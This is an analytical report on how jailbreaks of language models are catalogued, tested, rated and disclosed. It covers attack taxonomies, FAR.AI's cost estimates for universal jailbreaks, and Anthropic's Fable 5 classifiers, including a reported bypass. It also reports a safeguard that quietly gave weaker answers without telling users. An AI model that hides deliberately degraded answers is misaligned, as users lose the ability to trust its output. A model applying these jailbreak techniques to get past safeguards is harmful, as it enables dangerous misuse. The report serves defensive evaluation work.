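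MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, had this difficulty with version 0.5 of its Jailbreak Benchmark. That version graded a model's answers to hazardous prompts, then applied known jailbreak techniques to the same prompts and measured how far the grade fell. But it grouped the attacks under loose descriptive labels, so users couldn't easily tell which kinds of attack a model resisted.

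For version 0.7, *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) first sets out a taxonomy of four families of techniques. Later versions will use attacks chosen from this taxonomy.

| Family | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| Perturbation | Changes the wording or spelling of a request but keeps its meaning |
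| Encoding abuse | Hides the request in a code or an unusual format |
| Overt carriers | Openly tells the model to drop its rules or take on a role |
| Composition and ordering | Arranges pieces of text within one prompt so that the whole gets past the safeguards |

Each family divides into narrower categories, and every prompt belongs to exactly one of the narrowest. The definitions should be clear enough that two people working separately would put the same prompt in the same category. A new technique gets a new category, and older prompts stay in theirs, so that scores for each category remain comparable across releases.

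To build the taxonomy, the researchers drafted a tree of categories and tried to place known attacks in it. Whenever an attack fitted two categories or none, they clarified the definitions or changed the tree, and logged the change. They stopped when they completed a full round without making any changes.

They found the attacks by searching research databases and public lists kept by practitioners, since some important techniques circulated informally before anyone published a paper on them. A separate rule lets in an attack that gets wide press coverage or spreads quickly among practitioners, because a library based on published research would otherwise always add such attacks late.

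Maple and colleagues' taxonomy leaves out prompts that mix several techniques when none is clearly dominant, though they plan to deal with these later. This omission is a problem because the strongest attack that Wei and colleagues tested in 2023 was such a combination. The taxonomy also excludes translated prompts, attacks spread over several turns, and instructions that reach a model through tools or documents.

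MLCommons announced version 0.7 as groundwork, "not a Benchmark release", and published no scores. Maple and colleagues thought scores could mislead because nobody had checked how reliable the automated graders were for each kind of attack. For example, a grader that can't read encoded answers would count successful encoding attacks as failures.

### The maintenance cycle

Taken together, the methods of these and other projects suggest a cycle of seven steps.

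| Step | What a model or program can do | What still needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Search forums, papers and the developer's own traffic | Handle private reports and judge whether to trust them |
| Remove duplicates | Group prompts with similar wording or meaning | Check groups that seem to mix techniques |
| Separate template from payload | Find the boundary and leave an empty slot | Correct prompts with no clear boundary |
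| Assign a family | Suggest a category from written definitions | Settle unclear cases and create new categories |
| Test on current versions | Insert many payloads, run the prompts and grade the answers | Review the payloads and check a sample of the grades |
| Record the result | Save the date, model version, settings and success rate | Almost nothing |
| Retire or keep | Apply a fixed rule to the results | Choose the rule |

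**Collection.** Software can gather jailbreaks that people post publicly, but many of the best ones come from researchers, who may have trouble reporting them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks to AI companies, even though companies can usually fix the ones they know about. Gleave is the chief executive of FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI safeguards. If they are right, companies' libraries are missing jailbreaks that well-meaning people already know about.

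A library can group near-copies of a template under one entry and count that entry once, so that a popular template doesn't dominate the average. It should still test several of the near-copies, because a safeguard that stops a known template may miss light rewordings of it, as OpenAI's did in 2023.

Piet and colleagues had already automated separating the template from the payload, and a model can also suggest which family the template belongs to. A person is most useful when a prompt fits no existing family, since it may be the first example of a new technique and a model may put it in the nearest family instead.

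**Payloads.** A language model can write harmful requests in bulk, but somebody has to check that they make technical sense and are harmful. FAR.AI had two specialists review each of the 180 technical requests it prepared for its July 2026 tests. The specialists mostly agreed about biology, nuclear topics and computer security, but agreed less about chemistry and explosives, where the same procedure may have industrial or educational uses.

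A jailbreak's success rate is hard to interpret without a date and a model version, because an update can change it sharply, as Chen and colleagues found with GPT-4. A developer can save all three in one record, along with its severity rating for the jailbreak.

### Old templates as regression tests

A template that no longer works is still useful as a *regression test*, which developers rerun after each change to check that an old problem hasn't come back. A retrained classifier may miss an attack it used to catch, and an old template may work again on a new main model.

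Safeguards also don't always improve evenly. In FAR.AI's tests, combinations chosen by an expert included ten universal jailbreaks for biology against Grok 4.3 and none against its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, the number stayed about the same or rose. A developer that tested only biology after this update would have wrongly concluded that the safeguards had improved overall.

Old templates should not count towards the main score, though. If 1,000 old templates succeed 1% of the time and 20 new ones succeed half the time, the average is about 2%, which hides a serious weakness. Retiring a template can therefore mean moving it from the main test to the regression set. The developer then uses the regression set to check whether any old template has started working again, and judges current security by the new templates in the main test.

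Running a growing library takes money, but a developer doesn't need to try every template with every payload. FAR.AI had 1,500 combinations of techniques, 360 harmful requests and four models, and testing everything would have taken 2.16 million attempts. It began with 40 of the requests, eight from each area, which took 240,000 attempts. It tested a combination further in an area only if the combination worked on at least four of that area's eight requests.

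This discards few strong attacks, because a combination that works on 75% of requests has about a 97% chance of working on at least four of eight chosen at random. A regression test could use the same shortcut, though it might miss a template that has started to work, but only occasionally.

### Why public libraries go stale

*The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety testing, gives three reasons why fixed tests lose value. Developers fix the weaknesses the tests reveal, the test prompts end up in training data, and attackers invent techniques the tests don't include.

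A developer that takes safety seriously has good reason to train on every public template it can find. This isn't cheating, and it makes users safer, but it also makes the public library a worse measure of how safe they are. A low attack success rate may then mean that the model resists jailbreaks in general, or only that it was trained on these templates.

Part of a library can stay private. Maple and colleagues withhold exact templates and recommend releasing test material only to approved users, which also keeps it away from attackers. But outsiders then can't check the results. A private library still goes stale, though more slowly, if the developer keeps fixing the weaknesses it reveals.

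The tests therefore have to change, which makes new scores hard to compare with old ones. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) recommends treating a security benchmark like a consumer price index, in which the basket of goods changes along with what people buy. Statisticians often price the old and new baskets for the same period to link the two series. A developer could likewise run its old and new libraries on the same model version to see how much of a change in the score comes from the tests.

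### Generating new tests automatically

Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft and Johns Hopkins University designed a benchmark that can be rebuilt with little human effort. Their procedure for single-turn attacks works as follows.

1. Take 200 harmful requests and run four published attack methods on them, using four small open models as practice targets.
2. Put all the resulting prompts into one pool.
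3. Count how many of the four practice models each prompt jailbreaks.
4. Keep the prompts with the highest counts and use the same set to test every other model.

Prompts chosen at random from the pool succeeded 53.1% of the time on the ten test models. Those with the highest counts succeeded 81.8% of the time, so success on small open models was a good predictor of success on other models.

However, the most effective prompts did not make the best benchmark. They covered only 77.5% of the harmful requests and clearly separated 71% of the pairs of models, compared with 87% for the random selection. When nearly every model fails a test, it is hard to tell which is safer. Taking the best prompts for each request in turn lowered the success rate to 73.3%, but it covered every request and separated 84% of the pairs.

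Running this procedure again produces new prompts, which helps if developers have trained on the old ones, but the prompts still come from the same attack methods. Somebody has to add new methods as researchers publish them, which usually takes an engineer some time.

Fang and colleagues automated this part too. One language model reads a paper and writes a plan, another turns the plan into a program, and a third compares the program with the plan line by line and sends back corrections. The system then runs the attack under the paper's test conditions and compares its success rate with the one the paper reported.

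It reproduced 30 attacks, eight of them without any code from the original researchers, and took 28 minutes per attack on average. The reproduced attacks' success rates were on average 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones, but this average makes the method look more accurate than it was, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. The average size of the gap was 5.7 points, and individual results ranged from 16 points below the published rate to 20 points above it.

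The procedure may also favour high results. If an attack fell more than ten points short of the published rate, another model tried to repair it, but attacks that did too well received no such check. A gap of a few points hardly matters when a developer wants to know whether a new technique threatens a product, but it matters more when the developer is measuring a small improvement in its defences.

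Attackers can use similar tools to turn papers into working attacks, so a developer benefits only if it runs the new test and acts on the result before attackers have a working version. The system also works only for published techniques.

*MobileJailBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that operate phones, generates new tasks from weaknesses found in earlier tests. This concentrates testing where an agent has already failed, but it makes scores harder to compare over time because the new tasks are chosen to be difficult.

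### What it costs to find a universal jailbreak

In July 2026, FAR.AI compared the safeguards of four flagship models using a library of 67 attack techniques (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). Most of the techniques came from papers, code repositories and online communities, and the researchers added a few of their own. They rewrote the techniques instead of copying public prompts because they expected developers to have blocked the exact wording of well-known attacks.

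Of the 67 techniques, 23 carry the harmful request, 21 add something to make the model more willing, 17 change the form of the text, and six are fixed follow-up messages. Together they allow more than 100 million combinations. The researchers tested 1,000 chosen at random and 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer.

The 360 harmful requests covered five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one area.

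| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The cheapest jailbreak cost $24 and worked on Grok 4.5 in the cyber area. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes the $58 attack on Grok as working in every area tested. The full report counts jailbreaks that work in at least one area, so the announcement overstates how broadly the $58 attack works.

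The figures for Claude and GPT are statistical lower bounds, because the tests found no attack whose cost the researchers could measure. All the estimates assume the attacker has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend.

The expert's combinations succeeded far more often than the random ones, but they mostly exploited the same weak areas. When the ten pairings of a model (Grok or Gemini) with an area were ranked by success rate, the random and expert attacks gave nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.93 (1 would mean exactly the same order). A low-effort random test can therefore show a developer where its defences are weakest, but it greatly understates how many jailbreaks a skilled person would find.

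The real number of universal jailbreaks may also be higher than reported, because the automated graders often missed successful attacks. Compared with human judgements of 600 answers, they missed 23.6% of successful attacks and wrongly counted 2.3% of failed ones as successes. If they missed successes at that rate everywhere, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach a measured rate of 75%.

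The graders missed 33% of successes in biology. If they missed that share for every jailbreak, even one that always worked would average only 67% and fail to qualify as universal. The misses can't have been spread that evenly, since Grok 4.3 did have universal jailbreaks in biology, but the count of zero for Grok 4.5 is still weaker evidence than it looks. The comparison between models is more reliable, because the graders missed successes on Gemini and Grok 4.3 at similar rates.

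FAR.AI also turned the techniques into a *Minimal Standard*, which requires that no known or easily found version of these attacks reliably gets dangerous help from a model. Timm and colleagues argue that a developer can meet it with defences that competitors already use and have publicly described. Failing the standard is good evidence of weak safeguards, but a model can pass by resisting only a particular set of attacks, which FAR.AI plans to update.

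### Why experts still break models that pass

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, but UK AISI reportedly found some in every round of testing before the GPT-5.6 launch. Both results can be right, for several reasons.

The main limitation is that FAR.AI's attacks were fixed in advance. Even the follow-up messages stayed the same whatever the model had answered. A human expert can read a refusal, change the attack and try again, and some programs do the same. The attack that Xin and colleagues adapted to a filter did far better once it had such feedback. Timm and colleagues consider these methods especially effective against the strongest defences, but left them out because they cost too much to run across so many requests. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Gleave also says that FAR.AI deliberately did not set the hardest possible test.

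UK AISI and FAR.AI also tested at different times, so the safeguards they faced were not identical. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks that UK AISI reported before the launch, and FAR.AI tested the released product in mid-July.

FAR.AI also tried only a tiny share of the possible combinations. If one in 1,000 were a universal jailbreak, there would be more than 100,000 of them, but a random sample of 1,000 combinations would still contain none about 37% of the time. The expert's 500 choices make it less likely that so many were missed, but don't rule it out.

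A developer therefore needs both kinds of test. It can run a library automatically on every new version and get results that are easy to compare. Expert testing is slower and harder to repeat, but it finds attacks that the library doesn't yet contain.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

UK AISI has measured progress by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk given after GPT-5's release, Xander Davies compared two unnamed models that came out six months apart. His team broke the older one in about ten minutes, using a public attack it already knew. The newer one took more than seven hours.

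Part of that increase comes from the attack library. The team needed only ten minutes when an attack it already had still worked, and probably took seven hours when it had to find or develop another. Blocking known attacks can therefore greatly increase the time without making new attacks much harder to find. But seven hours of expert work is a real obstacle for most people, and the testers' methods were also improving.

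Davies does not say whether the same company made both models. He reports that his team took between about 30 minutes and five hours to break the latest models from different companies, so some of the increase could reflect a difference between companies. By the time of the talk, the team had broken every model it had tested.

He attributes the progress mainly to targeted investment, such as separate classifiers and extra training, and much less to greater capability. In a competition that UK AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan AI, models with higher scores on GPQA, the science test, were only slightly harder to jailbreak.

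The best evidence for this view comes from comparing different subjects within the same model. One model took about five hours to jailbreak for a narrow set of biological misuse requests and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Its general capability was the same in both cases, so capability alone can't explain the difference. The developer had put much more work into preventing biological misuse.

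FAR.AI's results also support this. All four models were their companies' flagships, but the estimated cost of a jailbreak differed more than a hundredfold, and Timm and colleagues credit the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences. Capability may still help where a developer uses it for safety, since they note that models are generally harder to jailbreak when they reason for longer.

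Davies expects attacks to become more sophisticated as defences improve, at least where determined people keep trying. Expert hours are then hard to compare across years, because the experts and their tools also change. Testers could partly correct for this by trying their newest attacks on an older model, if the developer still runs it with its original safeguards.

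## 2026: Launching with broad filters, then patching and narrowing them

Expert testing shows how strong a model's safeguards are on one date, and Claude Fable 5 is the fullest public case of how safeguards change afterwards. Anthropic released the model in June 2026, withdrew it three days later, brought it back with a new classifier and then relaxed its filters in stages. Most of the figures come from Anthropic, and they cover blocked requests in far more detail than missed attacks.

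### A large safety margin

Fable 5 belongs to what Anthropic calls its Mythos class of models. Anthropic at first judged this class too disruptive for general use and gave only a handful of organisations access. It released a public version less than three months later (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026).

On 9 June Anthropic launched one model under two names. Mythos 5, with safeguards lifted in some areas, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 went to the public, with classifiers that passed risky requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8.

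In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on these safeguards by moving staff from other teams. It still chose to block too much rather than too little. It set a larger safety margin for cybersecurity than at any of its earlier launches, and the classifiers blocked almost every biology question.

In July Anthropic published the four categories that its cybersecurity classifiers should tell apart.

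| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find | Block, until Anthropic can better control who gets access |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
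| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, analysing logs | Allow |

*Dual use* means that attackers and defenders need the same thing. The line between the two dual-use categories depends partly on whether other models could find the same vulnerability, which isn't in the prompt. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) has an example from a later model. According to Anthropic, an unnamed security firm reported that every other frontier model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. Under Anthropic's rule, the classifiers should stop Fable from finding that sixth and could let it find the rest. But one request can turn up both kinds of bug, and nobody knows which before the search runs. The correct label for the same request under the same written rule also changes when a competitor releases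 a better model.

The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), put the average share of sessions affected by the safeguards at less than 5%. For someone with 20 sessions a week, that is less than once a week. But the average includes people who never ask about biology or security, and a biologist would have encountered the safeguards in almost every session.

### Complaints from the first day

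Users started complaining within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that even Andrej Karpathy, a well-known researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, found the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Anthropic's head of product management told Fortune that the company knew it would block some harmless requests at first, and wanted to release the model as soon as it safely could.

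The angriest complaints were about a different safeguard. When Fable 5 detected a request about cutting-edge AI development, it deliberately gave a weaker answer without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers objected that they could no longer tell whether a poor answer was the best the model could do. The company apologised the next day and said it would make the safeguard visible.

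Notifying users when Opus has answered instead also helps the developer keep the classifier accurate, because users can complain about the switch and the developer can use their complaints to find likely false positives. Users have nothing specific to report when they get a quietly weakened answer.

In the same statement, Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers to deal with new threats, and this happened within three weeks.

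### The bypass and the suspension

On 12 June the US government imposed export controls, effective immediately, that barred Anthropic from offering either model to foreign nationals anywhere, including inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

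Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models, and many less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the demonstration, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 and two OpenAI models. The company concluded that the bypass only allowed work within the safety margin, where the classifiers block work that is probably harmless.

At least one outside expert agreed. Willison (2026) quotes an article in The Atlantic in which Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, called the behaviour in the report "the model working as intended" for cyberdefence. She had read a copy of the report that Anthropic gave her, and said the company was not paying her.

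Anthropic trained a new classifier against the reported technique anyway. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again from 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 had been available to the public for three days when it was suspended, and it returned on 1 July after a suspension of 19 days.

### What "over 99%" covers

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. News reports such as *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) repeated the figure, but it is Anthropic's own measurement, and the announcement doesn't give the number of attempts tested. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers found both extraordinarily strong, but that judgement covers the whole system and doesn't confirm the 99%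 figure.

The attempts a classifier misses matter if an attacker can keep trying. If 1% of attempts got through and attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says that in the few cases its classifier misses, the answer may lack the detail an attacker would need. Those 100 attempts would also trigger about 99 blocks, which a company could notice.

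A bigger uncertainty is how the classifier handles altered versions of the technique, for which Anthropic published no result.

The patch also made the classifier flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic didn't say how many more. Debugging is on the company's own list of things the classifiers should allow. Anthropic accepted these extra mistakes to close a bypass that, by its account, gave attackers nothing new.

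### Did the bypass have to be closed?

Wired reported in June 2026 that officials wanted the bypasses closed. They had some reason to be cautious. Anthropic had said a few months earlier that no existing safeguards were good enough for this class of model, and outsiders got around the new ones within days. A single report also shows only what someone achieved with a technique, and a determined attacker might achieve more. The industry had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity, so officials had no standard for judging whether this one was minor.

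Anthropic responded that making any model completely resistant to jailbreaks is "probably impossible". It expected people to find many minor jailbreaks in Fable 5 and a few narrow harmful ones, and aimed to find the major ones before criminals did. Some security practitioners agree. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* counts jailbreaks among the security problems that nobody will fully solve, and therefore calls for a common scale for deciding which jailbreaks to fix first.

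If any bypass were enough to suspend a model, probably no capable model could stay on the market. Anthropic has the better argument on this report, because weaker, publicly available models did the same work. Its argument would be stronger if someone else had run the comparison.

The argument doesn't apply to more serious jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe a recent universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time, to help with cyberattacks, so a model of this generation can have weaknesses that need fixing quickly. No universal jailbreak for Fable 5 was known as of 30 June, and FAR.AI's automated search in July didn't find one either.

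### Rewriting the biology rules

The July patch targeted one technique, and the next update, on 7 August, dealt with the biology classifier blocking harmless questions.

Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then made new training data from the revised constitution, retrained the classifier and checked that the new version still generally blocked harmful and dual-use research. In the company's own tests across its products, about 85% fewer biology questions went to the weaker model.

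Users could now use Fable 5 to understand symptoms, read lab results and learn biology, and clinicians could use it for more of their work. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, which had replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback for biology. Anthropic acknowledged that this left Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

Clearer rules can't fully solve this problem, because some medical research involves the same steps as making something dangerous. Producing a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Forbidding these subjects would block medical work, but allowing them could let people misuse the model by posing as researchers.

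### What an 85% drop can hide

The August announcement gives no false negative rate. The 85% figure doesn't show how many harmful requests the new classifier misses, because they are so rare that missing some hardly affects the total. For example, if the old classifier blocked 10,000 biology requests, ten of them harmful, and the new one blocks 1,500, the drop is 85% whether those 1,500 include all ten harmful requests or none.

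| | Old classifier | New one, if it still catches all ten | New one, if it catches only five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 9,990 | 1,490 | 1,495 |
| Drop in total blocks | – | 85% | 85% |

The company would report the same improvement in both cases. It could get an 85% drop by raising the threshold on the old classifier, without any new rules or training data. Anthropic says the retrained classifier is better at telling harmless questions from dual-use ones, and the work it describes makes that plausible. To demonstrate this, the company would have to publish the share of harmful prompts that each version catches on the same test set.

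Outside tests don't fill the gap. FAR.AI published its results on 29 July, nine days before Anthropic replaced the broad biology filter, so they apply to the old filter.

### Launching broad, late or narrow

Anthropic says that waiting for a better biology classifier would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months for everyone. A developer in this position has roughly three choices, and each burdens different people.

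| Choice | Who bears the cost | Where the classifier's mistakes turn up |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now with broad filters | People with harmless questions about the blocked subjects | Mostly among blocked requests |
| Launch later with better filters | Everyone who has to wait | In testing, as far as the tests resemble real use |
| Launch now with narrow filters | Victims of any misuse | Mostly among allowed requests |

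The last column gives a practical reason to start with a broad filter. Users often complain without being asked when a broad filter blocks harmless requests, but attackers won't report the attacks a narrow filter misses. Loosening a filter that is too strict should therefore take less labelling than tightening one that is too loose.

Whether the extra blocking is worthwhile depends on the harm it prevents. A broad filter pays for itself if

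m · h > F · c,

where m is the number of extra harmful answers it prevents, h the average harm each would do, F the number of extra harmless requests it blocks, and c the cost of each of those. Say it blocks a million extra harmless requests, and that getting the weaker model's answer instead costs each user 50 cents in lost time. The total is $500,000. If a typical harmful answer about hacking did $1,000 of damage, the filter would have to prevent 500 of them. For a biological attack that did $10 billion of damage, lowering the chance of one by 1 in 20,000 would be enough.

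These numbers are invented, but they show why Anthropic was stricter about biology than about security. They also show a weakness in the reasoning, because if h is large enough, the formula justifies almost any filter, including one that permanently blocks all biology questions. The justification for the August change was Anthropic's belief that a narrower filter would prevent nearly as much harm, and whether that is true depends on the miss rate, which Anthropic hasn't published.

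The formula also doesn't count customers who leave. Joseph Perla, who founded a routing company, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. The cost per blocked request would have been even higher if Anthropic hadn't had a weaker but capable model to answer instead.

When Anthropic can't tell from the prompt alone whether a request is legitimate, it checks the customer. Organisations can apply to its cyber or life sciences verification programme for access to Mythos, which has fewer restrictions. Checking each applicant takes staff time, but one check covers all of that customer's later requests, so nobody has to label them individually.

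### Further loosening in the autumn

Anthropic relaxed the filters again with the next two versions of the model. When it released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, the company said it had improved its safeguards, meaning that users were less likely to trigger them, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). It announced Fable 5.2 on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

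| Date | Change | Biology blocks, by Anthropic's count | Cybersecurity blocks, by Anthropic's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July | Classifier for the reported technique | – | More, by an unstated amount |
| 7 August | New biology rules | About 85% fewer | – |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | 85% fewer | Roughly 60% fewer per session for some users |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2, compared with 5.1 | About 40% fewer | About 60% fewer |

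The 85% figure for September is probably the August improvement counted again. If so, and if the other figures are comparable, biology blocks had fallen to about 9% of their launch level by November. Two cuts of 60% would leave cybersecurity blocks at 16% of their level before September. These are rough estimates, because Anthropic measured the changes in different ways and the September figure for cybersecurity applies only to some users.

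Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 across both subjects. Since blocks fell by 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in the other subject, about three quarters of the earlier blocks must have concerned cybersecurity, where the July patch had added false positives.

Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as 5.1's, but Help Net Security gives no figures. In December the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of AI risks. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the tracker showed that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. The tracker covers models from many companies, and the article doesn't link this finding to any one of them, so the finding can't show whether Fable's filters weakened as they narrowed.

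A developer also needs some record of past traffic to find the attacks its classifiers missed, but some companies don't want Anthropic to store their data. For most customers, Anthropic keeps data from these models for 30 days for safety monitoring. In November it was testing a system with Salesforce, Stripe and others that automatically monitors prompts and answers stored on the customer's own infrastructure.

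Kumari reports in *Explained* that OpenAI is developing another kind of safeguard, probes that can interrupt an answer or stop the model from using a tool. OpenAI will probably have to recheck the probes' thresholds when it updates the main model.

### How findings reach the people who can patch

Amazon's finding reached Anthropic's classifier team quickly because it alarmed the government. Most people who find a jailbreak have to look for a reporting channel, and what is available depends on the company and the subject. Barton-Cooper and Gleave surveyed these channels in August 2026.

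| Company | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks | Cybersecurity jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Paid bounty; researchers must be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement | Open to anyone through the HackerOne platform, unpaid, no such agreement |
| OpenAI | Paid bounty on similar terms | No comparable open channel described |
| Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI | Outside the scope of any disclosure programme | Outside the scope of any disclosure programme |

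The agreements are also a problem for other companies' classifiers, because a universal jailbreak often works on several companies' models and a researcher who reports it to one may not be free to warn the rest. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks that the company has already fixed. But under its cybersecurity programme, researchers can tell other affected companies and can publish once they have agreed on the timing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the company set this up because of the pressure over Fable 5. Their reason is that biological jailbreaks are at least as dangerous and still have the stricter terms.

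One reason companies keep findings secret is that anyone can use a jailbreak published before the patch is ready. Security researchers have long handled this risk with a limited embargo, usually a few months, after which they can publish. A permanent ban continues to protect the company's reputation after it stops protecting users.

Google argues that a disclosure programme is the wrong tool for jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. It relies instead on feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found that they could report individual answers but not describe a jailbreak method. They also got no confirmation that anyone had read their report. They dispute Google's reasoning too, because some defences, such as rapid response, can block a whole family of jailbreaks from a few examples.

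Even a report sent to a working address may not get a proper response. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed the company now called SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that its model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Companies usually listen to Gleave's organisation, which tests models for several developers, but they dispute how serious its findings are and decide for themselves when to act. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits is part of the reason, because a written record of a known risk could later help somebody prove negligence.

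Anthropic has written that people who find jailbreaks may sell them on the black market if legitimate channels don't pay well, but its own cybersecurity channel pays nothing.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to take in reports, grade them, alert every affected company at once and host shared data for training classifiers. They base the idea on CERT/CC, which has coordinated reports of software vulnerabilities since 1988. In July 2026 a group of university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI into CERT/CC's process, though companies can still ignore them. With shared training data, developers wouldn't each have to collect and label the same jailbreaks, but attackers could plant bad examples in it that would reach everyone's classifiers.

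### Rating a jailbreak's severity

A company that receives many reports has to decide which to deal with first. Anthropic's July proposal, drafted with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, rates cybersecurity jailbreaks from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the one below. The provisional level is based on the sum of four scores for how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works for, how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find.

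If the jailbreak offers nothing beyond existing tools, it is rated CJS-0 whatever its other scores would be. Otherwise, staff can raise the provisional level, for example when they have no quick fix, but they can't lower it. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

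Going by Anthropic's account of Amazon's report, the jailbreak that led to the suspension would score at or near zero on Anthropic's scale. The company wrote the scale just after that dispute and had an obvious interest in the result. That is a good reason for someone else to apply the criteria, though it doesn't make them wrong.

In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a similar draft. Each score runs from zero to three, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*.

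| Score | Zero | Three |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models and tools | About as capable as the model with no safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer it | A novice can launch an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Takes a lot of money, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

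The first two scores measure severity and the other two measure likelihood. Together they give a rating from low to critical. Capability gain counts most and limits how far the other scores can change the rating. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the draft before then.

Not everybody measures severity this way. The bounty programme 0DIN, in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, uses

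score = 10 · (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3R + 0.3F),

where V is the share of companies affected, M the share of models, R the share of forbidden subjects the jailbreak can be adapted to, and F the average fidelity of the answers. A jailbreak that works on three of five companies, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with 80% fidelity, scores 6.95 out of 10.

0DIN's formula doesn't include capability gain. A jailbreak that gets every model to explain something already in public textbooks could score close to 10 with 0DIN and zero with the Forum. The Forum's rating is more useful for deciding whether a jailbreak is urgent enough to wake someone at night. 0DIN's may be better for choosing what to add to a template library, since a jailbreak that works on many companies' models is less likely to stop working when one company releases a new version.

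### The same jailbreak can lose its rating

Both industry scales compare a jailbreak with the tools available on the day of the assessment, so the same jailbreak and model answer can be rated differently at different times. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the rating high. If a jailbroken model found it today, the rating would be zero because every scanner detects it.

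A developer therefore has to record the date of each rating and recheck old ones. Ratings can also rise, because a template that gets little of value from today's model may get expert help from its successor if the successor's safeguards don't stop it.

With a moving baseline, the developer can stop patching jailbreaks that no longer give attackers an advantage, and can narrow its filters. But the baseline includes other companies' models, even badly guarded ones. FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 cost $58. If attackers can get Grok's help with a task for that price, a jailbreak that gets the same help from Fable or GPT adds little and is rated low. One company's weak safeguards can therefore reduce the pressure on the others to fix theirs.

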